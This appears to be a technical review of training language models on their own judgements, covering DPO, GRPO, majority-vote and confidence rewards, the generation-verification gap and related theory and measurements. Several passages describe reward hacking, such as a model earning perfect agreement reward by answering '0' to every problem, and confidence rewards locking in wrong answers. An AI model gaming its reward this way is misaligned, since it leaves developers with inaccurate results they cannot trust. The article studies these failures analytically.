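# Training language models on their own judgements: how far self-rewarding can go and how it fails

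## How a model is trained on its own judgements, and which limits this might pass

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by repeatedly drawing a token according to those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further on its own answers. In this second stage, the model answers a question, the answer receives a score called a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from people or from a check against a known solution, but in a self-judging loop the model itself provides it in each round.

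The model is then called the policy when it produces answers and the judge when it scores them, whether or not both roles use the same weights. Ground truth means a correctness signal from outside the model, such as a reference answer, a program test or a checked proof. The open question is whether a training loop without ground truth can take a model past the human labels it started from and past the limits of its own judgement.

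### The training methods that the loop borrows

The standard way to turn human opinion into a reward is a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the one behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts. The reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a single score, r. Developers commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores and equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these chances match the recorded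 choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the policy to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones people compared.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best policy for the objective above determines the reward, up to a term that cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the preferences. Each training example consists of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Its loss is −log σ(β(a − b)), where a is the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to a frozen reference copy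 of the model, b is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and β sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the frozen copy. Each update favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The formula does not depend on who expressed the preference, so a self-judging loop can use it unchanged.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works from scores instead of pairs. Its inputs are a question, a group of sampled answers (64 per question in that work) and a reward for each answer. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get normalised scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only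 one of the four succeeds, it gets about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6 each. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. The older method that Ouyang and colleagues used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs another network to estimate how much reward to expect. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that PPO keeps in memory. GRPO drops the network that estimates reward, because it uses the group's mean reward instead.

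### From AI feedback to a judge that changes

The idea of replacing the human labeller with a model came before the idea of a loop. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the developer Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles, and trained on the rewrites. Then they showed a language model pairs of answers, each with one of 16 principles drawn at random, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They used the probabilities the model gave to the two options as labels. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. They fitted a reward model to the mixture and trained the policy against it. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful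 than assistants trained on human feedback. Policies trained for too long, though, became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the RLHF policy's 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The labelling model was much larger than the policy in this comparison. With a labeller the same size as the policy, raters still preferred the RLAIF summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, which suggests that the gain did not come only from a strong model teaching a weak one.

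Both projects trained a reward model on the AI labels and kept it fixed while it scored the policy's answers. Lee and colleagues point out that such a reward model goes stale, because it learned from the early policy's answers and the later policy writes different ones. They therefore also tried having the labelling model score every answer directly during training. For helpful dialogue, this scorer was a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which the policy started, and human raters preferred the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time. The model had thus already improved by training on its own scores.

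In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed updating the reward model during training instead of keeping it frozen. They argued that human preferences may limit a reward model to human-level performance, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve as the policy does. They used one set of weights as both policy and judge, so each round of training changed both.

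### The loop and its three kinds of reward

Most versions since then follow the same steps:

1. Collect questions, which people or a model may have written.
2. Sample several answers to each question from the current policy.
3. Score the answers with the judge.
4. Turn the scores into training material. For DPO, the best and worst answers to a question form a pair; for GRPO, the scores serve as rewards.
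5. Update the weights and go back to step 2 with the new policy and, where the two share weights, the new judge.

A round of DPO is typically a whole training run over thousands of pairs, whereas GRPO samples and scores new responses at every training step. Methods differ more in step 3, where researchers have tried three sources of reward.

A written grade is a reward taken from the judge's written assessment of an answer. Yuan and colleagues ask for a short justification and a score out of 5. Lee and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 to 10 and average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, so an even split between 7 and 8 counts as 7.5. Written grades suit any task whose quality somebody can describe in words, such as writing essays or giving advice. Their weakness is inconsistency. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a model may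 give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet prefer the second when it compares them. The reward can therefore depend on whether the model is asked to grade answers or compare them. The model may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

An agreement reward goes to whichever answer the model gives most often. In *TTRL*, by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the policy produces 64 answers to a question, and a program extracts the final result from each and treats the most frequent one as correct. Answers that match it receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can go wrong: the model's most probable answer may be false, or a small sample may fail to show which answer is most probable. Drawing more samples fixes only the second problem. Voting also requires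 answers that a program can compare, as in mathematics. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks lack such answers.

A confidence reward is computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output, so it needs neither a vote nor a grading prompt. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities at each token are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the answer. The score is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few continuations. Other variants reward low entropy (little spread in the probabilities) or a high probability for the answer as a whole. All of them reward the model for being confident, and *DE-Venus* (2026) warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

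### What "beyond its own capability" can mean

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled when training without labels works. Some of the confusion is about words, because a claim that a model has surpassed itself can refer to at least five different limits, some much easier to pass than others.

The human-label ceiling is the best performance that training can reach against a fixed reward learned from the available human preferences. Nobody can measure it exactly, so researchers estimate it by training a second model from the same start on the same human data, using an ordinary reward model or DPO. If the self-judging model performed better, that would show that its training got more out of those labels than the standard method did. It would not show superhuman ability, because the labels may have been few or careless. A weak comparison run also makes the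 ceiling look lower than it is.

The other four limits concern the starting model. To distinguish them, suppose that researchers take 100 questions with known answers and have the model answer each one 16 times before the loop begins.

| Limit | How to measure it on the starting model | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer accuracy | One answer per question, averaged over the 16 draws | 50 |
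| Initial majority accuracy | The most frequent of the 16 answers | 62 |
| Accuracy of the judge's picks | The answer among the 16 that the judge scores highest | 68 |
| Initial coverage | At least one of the 16 answers is right | 85 |

Suppose that after training on its own judgements, the model gets 58% of questions right when it answers each one once. Users would notice the improvement, but the starting model could have done better still by answering each question 16 times and taking a vote. Training has given the model's single answers some of the benefit of voting.

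A result above 62 is more interesting because a policy that had merely memorised the starting model's majority votes would stop at 62. Zuo and colleagues therefore treat initial majority accuracy as the natural upper bound for self-training, and they report passing it. Ordinary effects could explain this, since the votes may get better as the policy changes, or practice on one question may help with another.

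The limit of 68 is set by the starting judge, which failed to pick a right answer on 17 of the 85 questions where one was available. A trained policy that scores 75 must have exceeded what that judge could recognise among the first samples. Either the judge improved, the policy began to produce answers that were easier to judge correctly, or the training carried over between questions in ways that no single judgement contained. Of the five limits, passing this one comes closest to what people usually mean by outgrowing one's own judgement.

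Passing 85 would be the strongest result, because the policy would have to solve at least one question that none of the 16 original answers solved. But that figure depends on the number of answers drawn. With 1,000 answers per question, coverage might be 95, and a solution that seems new might be one the original model produced once in 500 tries. A policy can also solve new questions without passing 85. One with 80 right answers may have solved five questions outside the 85 while failing on others inside it, which only a question-by-question comparison would show. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always pass this limit either. *DeepSeekMath* trained a policy against a reward model fitted to the correctness of answers, and on two mathematics benchmarks the policy's majority accuracy rose while its coverage did not.

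### Two opposed expectations

Training a model on its own judgements may improve it because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 and 97 are such a pair takes one multiplication. If the same is true for language models, a judge can pick out right answers more often than the policy gives them, as in the invented example (68 against 50), and training can then make the policy give right answers more often. The improved policy in turn gives the judge better answers to choose from. Yuan and colleagues hope that the judge will also improve during training and bring further gains, although they expect that this effect "likely saturates in real-world settings".

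One objection is that a model cannot teach itself what it does not know. The judge learned from the same text as the policy and often shares its weights, and the loop adds no outside facts. Suppose that 11 of 16 answers give the same wrong year for a battle. A reward based on agreement rewards those 11, and training pushes the probability of the wrong year towards 1. He et al. argue that all agreement and confidence rewards work this way, by moving probability towards answers the model already favours. They call this sharpening, and it helps where the model's confidence matches correctness but does damage where it does not.

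The two views conflict less than they seem to. A climb from 50 to 68 in the invented example, or even to 85, needs no knowledge that the starting model lacked, because right answers to those questions were already among its samples. The disagreement is over the remaining 15 questions, where much depends on the kind of question. Self-judging will not produce a date that appeared nowhere in the training data, except by luck, but it might produce a proof, since a proof follows from things the model can already do. A loop that made each step more reliable could in principle complete an argument that used to break down halfway. He and colleagues leave this possibility open. Their sharpening analysis does not cover general-purpose loops with written grades, and they suggest that tasks where checking is much easier than solving may offer a way past the limit.

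## Theory: what a model's judgement can add to its own answers

Easy checking helps a self-judging loop only if the answers the judge keeps are better than the policy's average answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. They define it as the gain in quality from using a judge's scores to filter or reweight a model's answers, which researchers can measure before any training.

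### The gap and a worked example

Let J(f) stand for the average quality of the answers of a model f, measured against ground truth. A judge g scores every answer, and a rule w turns each score into a weight of zero or more. Multiply the probability of each answer by its weight, rescale so that the probabilities for each question again add up to 1, and the result is a new distribution of answers, f[w]. The gap is then

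gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

In a self-judging loop, f and g are the same model. The rule w depends on the training method. If developers train only on answers that score above a threshold, those answers get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift corresponds to a weight of exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so low-scoring answers become rarer without vanishing.

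Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time on each question in a set, and its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, which is 24 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy without the judge.

How much a 24-point gain means depends on how accurate the model already was. A model that is already 99% right can gain at most one point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle ones that only a very good judge would catch. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 24 points out of a possible 60, or 0.40. They divide question by question and then average, so this single division works only because every question in the example has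 the same rates.

A positive gap does not guarantee that training will improve the model. Song and colleagues list three conditions:

- The model's answers to a question must vary in quality. If it gave the same answer every time, the judge would have nothing to choose between.
- The judge must be informative, which is what the gap measures.
- The update must be faithful, meaning that the retrained model performs about as well as the filtered answers it learned from.

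Together, the conditions imply that the model improves by at least the gap minus the update error. If the update loses no more than 5 points, the model in the example gains at least 19 points.

Training can also raise a model's score by more than the gap. Song and colleagues found that retrained models scored higher than the filtered answers because they had learned the benchmark's expected answer format, though the underlying answers hadn't changed. Practice on easy problems could in principle also help with harder ones, but the study found only the formatting effect. A higher benchmark score after self-training is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than a gap measured directly.

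### Why the gains do not simply repeat

The retrained model is right 64% of the time, and the developers could apparently run the judge again. With the same acceptance rates, the second round gives about 83% and the third about 93%. Each round multiplies the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by 80/30, so they rise from 2:3 to 16:9 after the first round and 128:27 after the second.

This forecast is too optimistic, because it implies that any multiplier above 1 will eventually bring accuracy as close to 100% as one likes. Even a nearly useless judge, which accepted 51% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, would take the model from 40% to 99% in about 250 rounds.

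The flaw is the assumption that the judge's errors are independent from round to round. A judge that accepts a plausible mistake in one round will probably accept it again in the next. Suppose a fixed judge has the same overall acceptance rates as before but makes all its errors on 30 of the 100 questions. On those 30, it accepts every wrong answer and only a third of the right ones, perhaps because the questions all involve a misconception that the judge shares. On the other 70, it accepts every right answer and no wrong ones.

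After one round, the model gets the 70 questions right every time, but its accuracy on the other 30 has dropped from 40% to 18%. The average is about 75%. This is higher than the 64% in the first example because the average counts each question equally, while the judge accepts more answers to the questions it gets wrong. After the second round, accuracy on the 30 is 7% and the average is 72%. The average eventually falls to 70%.

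Average acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish these two judges, though one leads towards 100% accuracy and the other makes the model worse after a promising first round. Grading every answer several times and averaging would reduce only the first judge's errors. The final accuracy does not depend on the starting accuracy. If a fixed judge always prefers a wrong answer on 30 questions, and the policy sometimes produces that answer, the policy will learn to give it after enough rounds.

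Song and colleagues point out that the gap is certain to be positive if, on every question, the weights the judge gives to answers correlate positively with correctness. The second judge doesn't meet this condition on 30 questions. To do better than 70%, either the judge has to change or training on some questions has to correct the model's answers to others. Both can happen when the same model answers and judges, but the gap describes only a single round, so it can't be used to predict whether they will.

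### Can a closed loop add anything?

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what a model can gain from its own judgements, and at first seems to rule out improvement altogether. Under this theorem, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Here the source is the world, the signal is the trained model, and the processing is the training loop, which computes each new model from the previous one and some random numbers. The model therefore cannot end up with more information about the world than it had at the start, however many rounds the developers run.

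Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but attribute the improvement to computation. Information, in the theorem's sense, includes everything that unlimited computing could extract. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so working them out adds no information, but the result is still useful to anyone who needs them. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models contain "hidden knowledge" of this kind, which takes a lot of computation to reach by sampling but little to recognise.

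For example, it is easy to calculate the probability that a model assigns to a given answer by running the answer through the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the answer with the highest probability is much harder, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method is always fast.

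Picking the most likely word at each step can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over six continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely first word leads to A, and so to an answer with a probability of only 10%.

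In this theory, sharpening means training the model to directly produce the answer that scores highest on its own reward. In the simplest version, the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the starting model. After training, the model can produce in one attempt an answer that it previously had to find by generating many answers and comparing them.

This helps only if the answers that score highest are also good ones. Huang and colleagues treat that as an empirical premise and give some evidence for it. They drew 50 answers per question and kept the one with the highest probability. For many combinations of seven models and six tasks, this beat choosing the most likely token at each step. The result makes the premise plausible for tasks like those but does not prove it, and a popular misconception could easily be a model's most probable answer.

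The guarantees also depend on coverage, which Huang and colleagues define as the probability that the starting model puts on high-quality answers, not the number of questions it solves. They first analyse a method that samples several answers, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains on it, so the model cannot learn to imitate an answer that is never sampled. If the best answer turns up once in 1,000 draws, 50 samples have a 5% chance of including it, and 1,000 samples have a 63% chance. Huang and colleagues prove that this method succeeds when coverage is sufficient. They also prove that, with a fixed number of samples per question, no other method does substantially better in the worst case if it can only draw answers from the starting model and look up their probabilities.

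They also show that reinforcement learning can avoid the coverage requirement if it is designed to explore answers that the starting model rarely gives. This matters for the hardest questions, where ordinary sampling never finds a solution. But the exploration looks for high reward, and when the reward is the model's own confidence, it may well find a wrong answer that the model is confident in.

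So the theorem rules out new facts but allows new proofs and calculations, because the model already has their premises. In practice, the loop also takes in outside information about what counts as a good answer, because people usually write the grading instructions and often the questions.

### Why an agreement reward locks in the first majority

The loop's end point can be derived when the reward is agreement. He et al. start from the standard reinforcement learning objective, the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no net gain. This requires r − β log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer, where r is the answer's reward. The best new policy therefore multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

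Under majority voting, r is 1 for the most frequent answer and 0 for all others. If p is the probability of the most frequent answer before the update, its probability afterwards is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β). The arithmetic is the same as in the filtering example, where the factor was 80/30, but here the factor applies to the most frequent answer, whether or not it is right.

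Suppose that the model from the earlier example, which gives the same wrong year for a battle in 11 of 16 answers, gives the right year in 4 of the others. With β = 1, three complete updates raise the wrong year's share of answers from 69% to 86%, then 94%, then 98%. The right year's share falls from 25% to less than 2%. If the 11 answers had been right, the same training would have raised accuracy from 69% to 98%, and the reward would have been the same at every step.

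He and colleagues formalize this as a theorem under two assumptions: the most frequent answer stays the same in every round, and every update raises its probability. They conclude that the probability approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining distance shrinking by a factor that tends to e^(−1/β) per round. The final policy produces only responses that reach the majority answer, in the same relative proportions as the original policy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state a similar result, that a majority-vote reward drives the model's most likely answer to probability 1, which leads to reward hacking if that answer is wrong.

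The main conclusion is convincing, but some details depend on how developers train the model. He et al. measure drift from the latest policy, so each round starts where the last one stopped. Zhang et al.'s objective penalises drift from the initial policy. Taken literally, that penalty stops the climb after one complete step, at 86% in the battle example. This makes little difference in practice if the penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, the climb stops above 99.99%.

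The geometric rate describes an ideal case, because real training takes one small step per round and does not reach the optimum. Even if the probability keeps rising, as assumed, it could level off before reaching 1.

The assumption of a stable majority matters most. When two answers are almost equally common, chance can put the runner-up ahead in an early vote, and the loop may then converge on it instead. More importantly, the theorem treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. If both assumptions held on every question, the final accuracy would equal that of the initial majority vote. Zuo and colleagues reported higher accuracy than that, so the majority answer must have changed on some of their questions.

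Shared weights can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues mention a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its votes would be unanimous, so it would get a perfect reward on every problem, even though "0" may not have been the initial majority answer to any of them.

Their own remedy is to assess the reasoning as well as the final answer. They split each solution into steps and check, after each step, which candidate answer the model gives the highest probability. A solution earns more reward if its intermediate steps consistently point to its own final answer, and solutions that reach the same answer share the reward. This signal is finer than a simple vote, but the method still needs a good judge. Their convergence result assumes that the desired answer gets the highest reward and that wrong solutions are seldom scored as right. Under these assumptions, the time needed for a fixed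 improvement is at most proportional to 1/q, where q is the probability that the starting model gave to the desired answer. An answer that begins at 1 in 1,000 could take 100 times as long to bring out as one that begins at 1 in 10.

### Equations for a judge that changes

None of the results so far describes a judge that improves along with the policy, as Yuan and colleagues hoped it would. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to model this joint improvement with two equations inspired by physics.

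They track the model's uncertainty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer. S is the average uncertainty of an answer drawn at random. V is the average uncertainty of an answer the model selects from several, after discarding those it grades poorly. Lower numbers count as better, and V starts below S because selection helps. The equations say that both fall at a rate set by the gap between them:

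dS/dt = −αE and dV/dt = −βE, where E ≈ k(S − V) − b.

Here t is training time, and α and β measure how strongly the gap drives the policy and the judge, respectively (this β is unrelated to the drift penalty). If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially and both curves flatten.

In an example with b = 0, S starts at 10 and V at 6. If the judge does not improve (β = 0), S falls to 6 and stops. If α is 2 and β is 1, V falls too, and the two meet at 2. A judge that improves half as fast as the policy thus doubles the total gain, from 4 to 8, which is the theory's strongest argument for letting the judge learn.

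These equations do not prove that loops saturate, though. Saturation follows from Sun and colleagues' starting assumption that α exceeds β. If the two were equal, the gap would never close and the uncertainty would fall for ever, which is impossible because a negative log-probability cannot go below zero. Even α = 2 and β = 1.5 would take S in the example to −6, so the equations can only hold over a limited range. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning that it describes the shape of the curves without deriving it from how neural networks learn.

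Over ten passes through the training data, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty for Phi-4-mini, a small language model, on two sets of mathematics problems. The fit is encouraging, but it isn't a very demanding test, because exponential curves would fit many slowing processes about as well.

A more serious worry is that S and V measure confidence rather than correctness. In these runs the two rose together, and Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the harder set of training problems went from 30% to 45%. But on the question about the battle, S would also fall if the model became certain of the wrong year.

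### What the 2026 guarantees establish

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, and offer them as an explanation of why loops like the one of Yuan and colleagues succeed. However, their analysis defines the reward for an answer as the logarithm of its probability under the current model. This reward measures the model's confidence, so the guarantees don't cover the written grades that Yuan and colleagues used.

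The guarantee concerns the model's top answer to each question, meaning the complete answer to which it gives the highest probability. Fu and colleagues count a question as a failure if the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that the share of failures is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

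In this formula, T is the number of rounds and n is the number of examples per round, each consisting of a question and two answers. κ₀ is the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for the top answer, so it is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The constant c is the lowest probability of any top answer across all questions and rounds. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the next most likely answer.

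Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail on at least roughly a √(κ₀/n) share of questions, so a diffuse starting model may need a very large sample. In the formula for many rounds, κ₀ appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. They conclude from this that repeating the rounds overcomes a poor start.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The constant c covers every round, including the starting one, so 1/c is at least κ₀. The first term in the brackets, which does not shrink, is therefore always at least as large as the second, which shrinks as rounds are added. If the starting model is diffuse, the bound stays loose however long the loop runs.

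The bound also requires far more data than the thousands of pairs used in real runs. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000. If that is the lowest probability of any top answer, and every top answer is at least 10% more probable than its closest rival, the bound for δ = 0.5 guarantees nothing until n reaches roughly 15 million per round. Bounds of this kind are often loose, and real loops work with less data, but the theorem does not explain why.

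Fu and colleagues also make the standard learning-theory assumption that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal result of each update. Even if all their assumptions hold, the guarantee concerns only the model's certainty. A model that gave a wrong answer to every question with probability 1 would satisfy it perfectly. They show that rewarding confidence tends to produce a confident model, much as rewarding agreement produces a unanimous one. Whether such a model is also more accurate depends on whether its top answers were right, or became right during training, which the theorem does not address.

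### How much ground truth a weak judge can replace

Agreement and confidence can increase even when an answer is wrong, so developers may want to check the loop against some answers that people have verified. Song and colleagues note that a small labelled set could even correct a judge whose scores are backwards, because it would show that the weights need reversing. A single reversal could not fix a judge that is right on 70 questions and wrong on 30, but developers could still use the labels to measure how accurate the model had become. Labels are expensive, so a natural approach is to verify a few answers, have the judge grade thousands more, and use the verified answers to correct the judge's bias.

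*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correcting the judge's bias can more than halve the number of ground-truth labels needed to measure the model's accuracy. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still. This limits how far a judge can reduce the labelling needed to check the results of training, but it does not limit what training can achieve.

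The reason is that labels are needed to resolve whatever uncertainty the judge's verdicts leave. Suppose that the model's answers and the judge's verdicts are each right 80% of the time, and that the judge's errors are of the most convenient kind: it rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one. Of 100 answers, it accepts 60, which are all right and need no further checking. Half of the 40 it rejects are also right, so those still need labels. The variance left to resolve falls from 0.16 to 0.10 per answer, so 625 labels give the same precision as 1,000 would without the judge. If the judge is only as accurate as the model, the saving approaches one half only as their shared accuracy approaches 100%.

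The judge from the first worked example is at first more accurate than the model, so this limit does not apply. Its verdicts are right 74% of the time, and the model is right 40% of the time. After two rounds with fresh errors, the model has reached 83% and the judge only 78%, because the judge still rejects a fifth of right answers and accepts nearly a third of wrong ones. The limit of one half now applies, and this judge falls well short of it. Even with an unlimited supply of its verdicts, about 820 labels are needed to measure the model's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 labels would without the judge.

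## Measurements: do models judge answers better than they produce them?

Measuring the generation-verification gap before training shows whether a self-rewarding loop would start with a useful signal. Because training changes both the answers and the judge, this measurement can't predict whether training will exploit that signal or corrupt it.

### The 2024 measurements

In December 2024, Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights (0.5B to 72B). These were base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them in one of three ways:

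- **Multiple choice:** the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability for "Correct" serves as the score.
- **Written grade:** the model briefly justifies its opinion, then gives either a verdict of correct or incorrect or a score from 1 to 10.
- **Tournament:** the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go through to the next round.

The table gives results for one model family, Qwen-1.5, on GSM8K, a benchmark of about 1,300 school-level math word problems. The multiple-choice column shows the gain from keeping only the highest-scoring fifth of the answers to each question.

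| Model size | Accuracy (%) | Gap, multiple choice (points) | Gap, written verdict (points) | Relative gap, written verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 32B | 70.3 | −2.0 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 21.8 |

Most models had a small gap. No single way of judging added more than 8 points to any model's accuracy on GSM8K, whereas the invented judge in the theory section added 24. Requiring an answer to pass several kinds of judging helped a little. For Qwen-2 72B, the best single method gained 2.5 points, and all three methods combined (multiple choice and both kinds of written grade) gained 3.7. Song and colleagues compared the chosen answers with the model's average answer, not its majority vote, so even a positive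 gap may be smaller than the gain from voting.

They concluded that the smallest models cannot improve themselves. The results for written grades support this, since Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B all gained less than one point. The multiple-choice results are less consistent, as Qwen-2 0.5B gained as much as 4.6 points with one cut-off and lost 6.6 with another.

The gap in points did not grow steadily with the computing used in pretraining (the first stage of training). The relative gap did grow under some methods of judging, notably scores from 1 to 10, with exceptions such as a dip between Qwen-1.5 4B and 7B. Part of this growth may come from how the relative gap is calculated. If 127 of 128 answers to a question are right and the judge rejects the one mistake, the relative gap for that question is 100%, although accuracy rises by less than a point. Large models have more questions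 where nearly every answer is right. The upward trend in the relative gap also disappeared in two of the three families of instruction-trained models that Song and colleagues tested.

When models judged each other's answers, stronger judges produced larger gaps and stronger answerers produced smaller ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also reports that judges find it harder to detect strong answerers' mistakes. The judge may therefore need to improve along with the policy.

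Song and colleagues tested how much verdicts vary by having Qwen-1.5 models judge each answer 64 times. The larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers. This suggests that many of their errors are systematic, like those of the second judge in the theory section, so grading each answer more than once would help little.

### What happened over repeated rounds

Song and colleagues also ran the full loop on four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. They trained each model on the answers it had accepted in its own written verdicts, then had the new model answer and judge again. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K, and within four on MATH, a benchmark of harder problems. The larger models reached this point about as quickly as the smaller ones.

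The gap could vanish because the policy has learned all it can from the judge, or because its answers to each question no longer vary, whether right or wrong.

Coverage figures for the 7B model suggest some of both. With a few samples per question, coverage rose over the rounds, as it should if the model gives right answers more often. With many samples it fell, so the model had lost some right answers that it used to produce occasionally. This loss did not occur when Song and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with ground truth, but it returned when they used Qwen-1.5 72B, a model ten times the size of the policy, as a fixed judge. The loss therefore came from the judge's mistakes rather than from repeated training itself.

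The initial gap was also a poor guide to how long a model would keep improving. For the 7B model, multiple choice began with a gap of about 7 points and written verdicts with about 4, but the multiple-choice gap vanished after one round. Multiple choice immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, while written verdicts raised accuracy slightly on most questions and left more room for improvement in later rounds.

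### Can a model pick out its own best answer?

Several months before these measurements, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, questioned whether models are better at judging than at answering. They had 14 models, including GPT-4-turbo, write several answers to each question. They then asked each model to choose the best of its own answers, shown side by side, and compared its choice with an answer picked at random.

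The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (open-ended requests, with GPT-4 grading the replies out of 10). The model's choice was significantly better than a random one in only two of the comparisons. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 93.6% to 94.3%, while LLaMA-2 70B Chat's fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. Neither adding more examples to the prompt nor using examples with written reasoning reliably helped.

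This does not prove that the gap was zero, because the tests could easily miss a small one. Both groups tested the base version of LLaMA-2 70B on GSM8K. Jiang and colleagues found a gain of 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues, with 128 answers per question, found gains of 3.4 to 4.0 points from written grades. These results are compatible, but those for Llama-3 8B are harder to reconcile. Jiang and colleagues found a loss of 3.6 points, while Song and colleagues found a gain of 2 to 3.

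Averaged across all models, choosing an answer lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.0 point, but this is entirely due to LLaMA-2 7B, which dropped from 37% to 20%. Without it, the average is a gain of 0.2 points. The strongest models gained slightly on nearly every task, so the evidence better fits a very small gap in capable models than no gap.

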